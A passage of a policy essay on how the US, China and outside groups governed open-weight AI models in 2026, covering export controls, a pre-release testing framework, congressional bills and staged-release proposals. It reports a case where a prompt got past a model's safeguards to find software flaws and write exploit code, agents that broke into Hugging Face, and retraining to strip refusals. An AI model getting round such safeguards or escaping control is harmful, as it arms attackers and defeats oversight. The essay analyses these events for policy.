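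The case for restricting Chinese models is stronger when the concern is American companies building them into their own systems. The House committees fear that a model could behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that businesses will pass it on inside other products without saying where it came from. They compare these models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

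Keeping a suspect model out of a power company or government office would directly reduce this kind of risk. But this would protect against untrustworthy suppliers, and would apply equally to a closed Chinese model. It doesn't depend on the argument for gatekeeping, which is about what other people might do with the weights.

### Where restrictions stood in December 2026

By mid-October the US had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models or added any developer to the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower approach that combined bans on government purchases with technical defences and support for American open models. The House committees' November recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. The committees also propose sharing information about threats, penalising developers that copy models illicitly,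 and working with allies on lasting rules.

The biggest new restriction is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It covers certain data centres outside the US that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. According to guidance from 1 December, some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide case by case.

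The restrictions could delay new open models. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of Reuters' sources said the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Some Chinese developers also use Huawei processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether these processors can sustain long training runs at close to the level of Western developers.

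Slowing the next model has a security advantage over banning the use of an existing one, because it affects everyone who might have downloaded the new model, including criminals. It could also give defenders more time before open models catch up. But it slows useful models along with dangerous ones, has no effect on the weights of K3 or GLM-5.3, and leaves American developers free to publish equally capable models.

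### China's proposed export licences

The Chinese government may also limit open release. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that met any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
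- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

No Chinese model released by 20 October is estimated to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The size threshold would matter sooner, because four Chinese models, including K3, exceeded it, and the next flagships from DeepSeek and Z.ai might well exceed it too. The third test is so broad that it could cover a smaller model that does well in one narrow ranking.

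The draft would let the Chinese state decide whether a model can be released openly, a decision developers now make themselves. Open release could still continue, since the ministries could grant licences. ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property. Other parts of the proposal deal more directly with security, including hacking capabilities. A ministry that wanted to protect trade secrets might block a harmless model because its design was valuable, and allow a dangerous one that revealed nothing new.

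The ministries allowed a month for comments on the draft but required exporters to start registering immediately. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights, according to ChinaTalk. Models already public would be exempt, so developers had a reason to release large models before the rules were final.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft and published its weights on 4 November. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data because it didn't want to maximize an open model's offensive abilities. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

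## The US government's tests in 2026 and the exemption for open models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

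A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

### How the suspension began and ended

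The government acted on a report from Amazon, one of the companies in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers had found a prompt that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

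Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the comparison rests on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, since no developer can rule out narrow ways around its safeguards.

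| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US companies and agencies on a government list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed organisations, with others to follow |

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions set out in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

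Anthropic also added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Hugging Face's investigators ran into Fable's refusals about two weeks later, though it isn't known whether this classifier caused them.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Commerce had issued it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses it. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In this one, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela,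 but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Even if those provisions covered Fable, answering a user's prompt may not be an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

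The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the US a program in the form a computer runs doesn't count as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, a week before Commerce lifted it.

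Handing over a model's weights fits the idea of an export much better. But the rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which could cover published weights. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

### The June executive order

President Trump had signed an order on testing models ten days before the suspension. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

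*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they select with officials. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and its testing provisions cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

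It doesn't say what should follow a bad result, but officials had ways to respond. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Fable order showed that Commerce could also compel developers. A developer could skip the review, but it had reason to worry about how officials would react if they found a problem later.

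### The unpublished framework of 4 August

Officials presented the details of the voluntary review to industry staff at the White House on 4 August. They decided not to publish the document, so most of what is known about it comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the document defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The document doesn't clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

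Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) notes that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. That gap mattered in July, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

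The government asked for models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more realistic but leaves the developer less time to change anything. The benchmark required by the June order covers only hacking. Separately, leading American developers had agreed to let a task force overseen by CAISI test their models for biological and chemical dangers as well.

Secrecy makes it hard to hold the government to account as a gatekeeper. The threshold for coverage is classified too, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reports that Sam Hammond, another policy specialist, filed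 a freedom-of-information request for the framework. Without the framework, outsiders can't check whether the government treats competing companies alike.

### Why the framework leaves out open models

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest to giving an official reason for the exemption. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that he wanted to support American open-source AI and thought any regulatory regime would quickly become obsolete. His support for open-source AI is consistent with the administration's 2025 action plan, which promised open models a supportive environment. But his remark about regulation was general and would apply equally to closed models.

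Other reasons for the exemption are inferences. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, observe that open models did not yet match the best American ones. The industry had also just campaigned against restrictions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia met Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the week before the meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meeting itself. This shows that Nvidia had access, but not that it secured the exemption.

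Officials told the companies on 4 August that the exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping within two months, which may have made the administration reluctant to start another dispute. Another, simpler explanation is that the review depends on developers volunteering their models, and a company in Beijing has little reason to give the US government early access.

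The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says that open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability.

### Reviewing the models that can be withdrawn

A review before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. But the framework exempts open models, which can't be withdrawn, and reviews closed ones such as Fable, which Anthropic switched off and fixed in June. As Nolan points out, it also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

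The lower capability of open models is a poor reason to exempt them, because a model below the government's threshold would escape review anyway. The exemption changes the outcome only for an open model above the threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that treating open models differently will get harder to defend if they come close to the best closed models at hacking.

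The phrase "state-of-the-art" may also set a standard that rises as models improve, as the EU's does. The administration sped up its work on testing after Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking by autumn, but it might not have qualified for testing even without the exemption, because closed models had improved further by then.

A better defence of the exemption is that tests of closed models give early warning about open ones, as NTIA hoped in 2024. The June order would help defenders use that warning, for example through a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. But early warning helps an open developer decide whether to publish a particular model only if the government shares its results and somebody tests that model too.

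### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Anthropic would instead make testing compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Its position is more credible because it took it while objecting to an order that had just deprived it of its best product. But Anthropic also sells closed models, which are easier to fix after a bad test result.

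The same test would therefore affect the two kinds of developer differently. Anthropic could respond to a failure by changing the software around its model, but an open developer would have to change the model itself or withhold the weights. Testers would also need to examine modified versions of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Equal treatment would require different tests, because users of an open model receive the weights themselves.

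If open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, a 30-day review of each new open model would give defenders between a seventh and a quarter more time. The delay would do little harm by comparison, since a company that gives its model away would lose a month of publicity and, if it also sells access, some sales.

### When a test becomes a licence

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, attacked compulsory review as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks predicted models would pile up waiting for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay. Sacks also repeated his charge that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily meet.

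Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that large chains find such rules easier to follow. The comparison is also weak because the threshold a small AI company might cross is classified, so the company can't check it in advance as a restaurant can read the food-safety rules before it opens.

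Even a voluntary review can work somewhat like a licence. Some open-weight developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, while others expected the exemption to help companies catch up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That description fits the events of June better than the August framework as reported, because in June companies needed the government's agreement to release or restore particular models.

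Amodei's exemptions for small companies would ease their burden but weaken the security case for testing open models. A developer with little revenue can publish a dangerous model, which others can then run on a large scale. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, was a strong model that needed far less training than its rivals. A quick capability test could instead determine which models need fuller tests, and the government could pay for those. This would protect small firms without exempting models capable enough to be dangerous.

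Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. The body would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times. That could make the rules more predictable, but it would also strengthen Sacks's complaint about capture if the largest closed developers had the most influence.

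### Testing models from abroad

The US government can't compel Moonshot to submit a model before release, but it can test what Moonshot makes available, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3 before the company released the weights. If Moonshot had published the weights at launch, the agencies could only have told people about a model that was already in circulation.

The agencies also had no power to stop the release, whatever they found. Congress could require a test before American companies host or distribute a foreign model, but people could still download it from elsewhere. An effective test of a foreign model would need the cooperation of the developer or its government. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill to let American labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts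 on shared testing protocols and ways to verify them.

The difficulty with foreign models doesn't justify exempting American ones. OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta all publish weights and are subject to US law. But a rule that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would leave users with the best Chinese model, so its security benefit would depend on how far ahead of Chinese models the American open models were. In late 2026 the leading open models were mostly Chinese.

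### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties do not go as far as Anthropic's request that the government have the power to block a release.

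The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, the figure California used, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes. Even if the bill applied to foreign developers, it would probably not have covered any Chinese open model released by 20 October, since none was estimated to have reached that threshold.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The elections on 3 November then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

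The original would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covered. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She published an outline on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

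Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His existing AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous system. The act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A model that its developer gives away might never reach the revenue threshold.

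The Open-Source AI Leadership Act appears to be the bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. This would address dependence on Chinese suppliers, but promoting a model does not show whether it is safe to publish. The bill had advanced in Congress by early September, and its progress since then is unclear.

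Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The administration still prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). When Trump's AI task force met in November, officials were still discussing pre-release tests as voluntary for developers, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

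## Three proposals between open and closed release

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. It can show the model to a few outsiders first, delay publishing the weights by some months, or give copies only to researchers it trusts. Three proposals would turn these options into rules.

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, want developers to release each model in a way that matches its risk. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, wants American laboratories to publish weights on a schedule in return for protection from antitrust law. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want to limit downloads of the riskiest models to vetted scientists.

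### Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which a leading open-weight developer helped write, covers only open models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier. Concordia AI had already written a general framework with Shanghai AI Lab, but many of its measures assume that the developer can check customers, filter requests and withdraw a model. The new framework is an attempt to find measures that work without those powers.

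It takes red lines and yellow lines from the general framework. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safety measures. Separate red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The developer considers four dimensions to judge where a model stands.

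| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, without monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, accidents and faults in the model | More people can alter the model and pass on a version without safeguards |
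| Enabling capability | Which harmful tasks the model makes possible | The developer has to measure the most that a skilled attacker could get from it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model too |

The developer combines these dimensions into one judgement instead of setting a separate test for each. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second.

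Triggers are lower for open weights because a closed developer's controls reduce some of the risk. Suppose a closed model and an open model can each guide a hobbyist through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure. The closed developer may be able to stay below the threshold by blocking such requests and banning the people who make them. The open developer can't do either, so it should treat its model as having crossed the threshold. Tse and colleagues don't quantify how much lower the trigger should be.

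The developer then places the model in a green, yellow, or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model, provided that modified versions would also be acceptably safe. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to certain users, and suspend the release of a red one.

The framework leaves so much room for judgement that two developers could classify Kimi K3 differently and both claim to have followed it. Government testers had found that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks with some human help. It needs expensive hardware, and Tse and colleagues think this cost means the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A developer that stressed the cost might choose green, while another might choose yellow because hosting companies rent out K3 cheaply and small businesses have weak defences.

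The fourth dimension is especially hard to apply to a published model. Tse and colleagues write that whether a model is acceptable may depend on the resilience of the society that receives it, but published weights reach every society at once. A model that large American banks can withstand may be too dangerous for hospitals in a country with few security specialists. A developer that considers only its own country leaves others with a risk they can't absorb, while one that considers the least protected country may publish very little.

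Thinking Machines Lab, the American developer of the open-weight model Inkling, also considers whether society is ready for a release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports and releasing models in stages to help defenders prepare. Under this approach, a developer can improve society's resilience as well as measure it.

### Measures at each stage

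The framework puts most of the work before release, while the developer can still change the model.

- **Before training:** The developer filters hazardous material out of the data. It also estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Because this difference grows with the size of the model, the developer should consider it when deciding how large a model to train.
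- **After training:** The developer modifies the model as an attacker would, then compares the result with existing models. It tries to make the safeguards harder to remove. If it later changes the training method, the model's tools or the form of release, it repeats the affected tests.
- **At release:** The developer decides who gets access and publishes detailed documentation. It can supply separate filters for requests and answers, which anyone with the weights can switch off but which still help to prevent accidents.
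- **After release:** The developer watches public collections of modified versions and looks for patterns of misuse on comparable closed models. Hosting platforms take over the job of checking users' identities and monitoring what they do.

The amount of testing depends partly on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort, but the standard, like the EU's, rises as closed models improve, so a simplified evaluation might fail to show that a model had crossed a red line.

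Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human control, out of their framework's list of risks that open release makes worse. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives their reasoning some support, since the agents ran on closed models. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype afterwards, and nobody could do that to every copy of an open model. Open release could therefore make a loss of control harder to stop even if it didn't make one more likely.

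### What binds a developer to the framework

The framework's weakest point is that it is voluntary. The developer chooses the zone for its own model, no outside body can overrule that choice, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. Some of the measures overlap with binding duties under the EU's AI Act, but only providers covered by the Act must carry them out. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

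They cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. According to Z.ai's August statement, security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, and then more people got access through a hosted service. Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The staged release may have given defenders time to prepare, but Z.ai still published a model that could write working attacks on Firefox. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in or why its hacking ability was acceptable. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse the release would at least have required Z.ai to justify it.

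### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that Congress create a safe harbor protecting AI laboratories from antitrust liability so that they could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, a laboratory that claimed this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute's *New Policy Memo*, which names Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer as the proposal's authors, describes the releases as an obligation.

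Laboratories want the protection because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Lawfare lists safety cooperation that companies might consider, including shared computing, common testing standards and agreements to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems.

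The public would get a steadier supply of American open models. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers can't plan around American releases because these are voluntary and irregular. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carried one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models.

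The institute expects competition between hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing. But Kimi K3's licence probably kept most hosts from undercutting Moonshot, so scheduled releases would need terms that let hosts compete on price.

Another security argument for American models is that they are safer for the people who use them. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A business that builds on a more resistant model is safer, but an attacker who downloads the same model can still remove its refusals.

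Other writers share part of the aim. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority. *Position* (2025) proposes a milder requirement that laboratories release small "analog" models for outsiders to study in place of the full ones. Small models would be safer to publish but unlikely to replace large Chinese models in demanding work.

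### How the release date changes the risk

Suppose an American laboratory launches a closed model on 1 January. If open models trail closed ones by four months, an equally capable open model will appear on 1 May. If the laboratory publishes its weights after six months, on 1 July, it adds little to the capability available to the public, because people have had an equivalent model for two months. If it publishes them after two months, on 1 March, the public gets that capability two months earlier than it otherwise would.

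The number of months gained is the lag minus the delay, or zero if the delay is longer. The result is sensitive to the lag.

| How far open models trail | Gain if released after 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 4 months | 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 7 months | 5 months | 3 months | 1 month |

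Recent estimates are that open models trail closed ones in general capability by around three or four months, although Scott Alexander put the lag at about six in Astral Codex Ten. AISI's estimate for hacking is four to seven months. Releasing a model openly after six months could therefore add nothing to the general capability of open models but still give attackers better hacking tools a month sooner.

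These figures rest on four assumptions:

1. The laboratory publishes a version as capable as the closed model was at launch.
2. The usual lag applies to this model, and to the particular ability that makes it dangerous.
3. Other developers would have published an equivalent model anyway. If China's proposed export licences or US limits on computing stop them, even a release after six months could add a great deal.
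4. The release doesn't help rivals catch up. If they learn from the published weights, the lag may be shorter for the next model, and a schedule that once added little could become too fast.

Delaying a release for security may defeat its commercial purpose. If a laboratory waits until its release gives the public no new capability, its model will be no better than one people can already download. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that a release must be strong enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening existing firms' intellectual property. It thinks there is a zone where a release can meet all three conditions, but calls it narrow.

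A delayed American model could still attract businesses that distrust Chinese suppliers or want a better licence. A laboratory might also publish earlier if it removed the most dangerous knowledge, as Moonshot tried to do with the hacking material for K3.1 Pro. The model could then surpass its open rivals in general ability but not in hacking. The independent evaluators would have to check whether users could restore the missing abilities, and they would need to be free to delay the release regardless of the schedule.

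### What the protection is worth

The weakest part of the trade is what it offers the laboratories, which may already be allowed to do much of what the safe harbor would permit. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

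The government could also reassure companies about antitrust without asking for open weights in return. In 2014 the two agencies published a statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, provided that companies avoided subjects such as prices and output. Similar guidance for AI would let laboratories warn one another about attacks and attempts at distillation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety cooperation. If the government provides this guidance, laboratories will have less reason to accept a release schedule.

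Such guidance might not cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, antitrust enforcers could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and existing safe harbors offer only partial protection.

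Congress could protect the sharing of security information with little harm to competition, but laboratories might not consider that protection enough reason to publish their weights. They would value protection for a coordinated slowdown much more, but it would allow the leading closed developers to agree on how quickly they compete.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but he sees a conflict of interest because cheaper rivals threaten their business (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Scheduled releases would answer some of this criticism, because the public would get models that compete with the laboratories' own products. They would do less about coordination at the frontier,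 because the published models would be older or weaker.

A laboratory can also refuse the trade and keep its weights. If the strongest laboratory refuses, the others lose its help with security and the public doesn't get the model it most wanted. Congress could remove the protection from a laboratory that missed a scheduled release, but it couldn't take back weights that an evaluator had wrongly approved.

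### Downloads for vetted researchers

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could limit downloads to credentialed researchers.

The proposal borrows from dbGaP, a US government archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which holds such data on about half a million volunteers. Both restrict sensitive data to approved users, who must meet security standards.

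Suppose a university team wants to find out how much retraining it takes to remove a model's refusals. Trusted access to a hosted model, as with Claude Mythos, might let the team ask dangerous questions but would not normally let it alter the weights. If the team could download the weights, it could retrain the model however it liked and keep an unchanged copy so that others could check its work. It also wouldn't need permission for each experiment, which matters if the results might embarrass the developer.

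Somebody still has to decide who counts as a credentialed researcher. If the developer decides, it can turn away its critics, much as OpenAI could choose who examined GPT-2. A university or public body could instead approve applicants and check that their computers were secure. Either way, the scheme would do little for competition, because Özcan and colleagues intend it for scientific work, not for start-ups that want to build products on the model.

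### What happens when one copy leaks

A single leak can undo the vetting for everyone, as happened with the first Llama. The comparison with biomedical archives is weakest here, because anyone with suitable hardware can use leaked weights. Leaked health records can seriously harm the people they describe, but most strangers have little use for them.

The risk also grows with the number of approved users. If each of *n* institutions has a probability *p* of leaking its copy within a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

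1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each institution has a 1% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% for 20 institutions, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. The 1% is only an illustration, and real risks would differ between institutions. But a scheme that vets each applicant well can still fail if it admits enough of them, because a thief needs to find only the least secure one.

After a leak, the developer could end its agreement with the institution responsible and refuse it another model. To trace leaks, the developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy before sharing it, but Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat such marks with some effort. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, a method that might encrypt a model so that only people with a key can modify it, though they describe such methods as early-stage. Withdrawing the model from the remaining researchers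 would punish honest users without affecting the leaked copies.

Developers should therefore assume that a model downloaded by vetted users may become public. Vetting could give defenders some time if the public model would be dangerous but manageable, but even a small chance of a leak may be too high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

Secure research environments, which Özcan and colleagues call sandboxes, reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one place and letting researchers work with a model without handling the raw weights. A well-equipped sandbox could let the university team run its retraining experiment and take away only the results. If someone stole a researcher's password, the operator could close the account. The operator could not recall stolen weights, but it would have far fewer copies to guard than if a hundred universities each had one.

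Researchers would give up some independence in return. The operator could see their work, refuse an experiment or shut the environment down. Researchers would also have to send the operator any confidential data they wanted to use, so they would lose some of the benefits of running a model locally. Özcan and colleagues recognise that sandboxes and vetting need continuing investment, and expect developers who value openness to help pay for them.

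They also ask whether models will eventually become too dangerous for any of these options, leaving most of the world without access. They accept that this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers could do more to help people use existing open models instead of always publishing stronger ones.

### Sharing duties along the supply chain

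None of these proposals gives a developer control over what people do with published weights. Other companies often have some control, because many people reach a model through a download site, a hosting service or an application. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides 15 safety measures among the original developer, the people who adapt its model, hosting services and application developers.

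Sexual images made without the subject's consent show how this could work. The original developer screens its training data for harmful material. Both the developer and anyone who adapts the model can add filters. A hosting site removes versions designed to make such images. An application developer detects the images and gives users a way to report abuse, and social networks limit their spread. If an offender gets past one company, another may still stop them.

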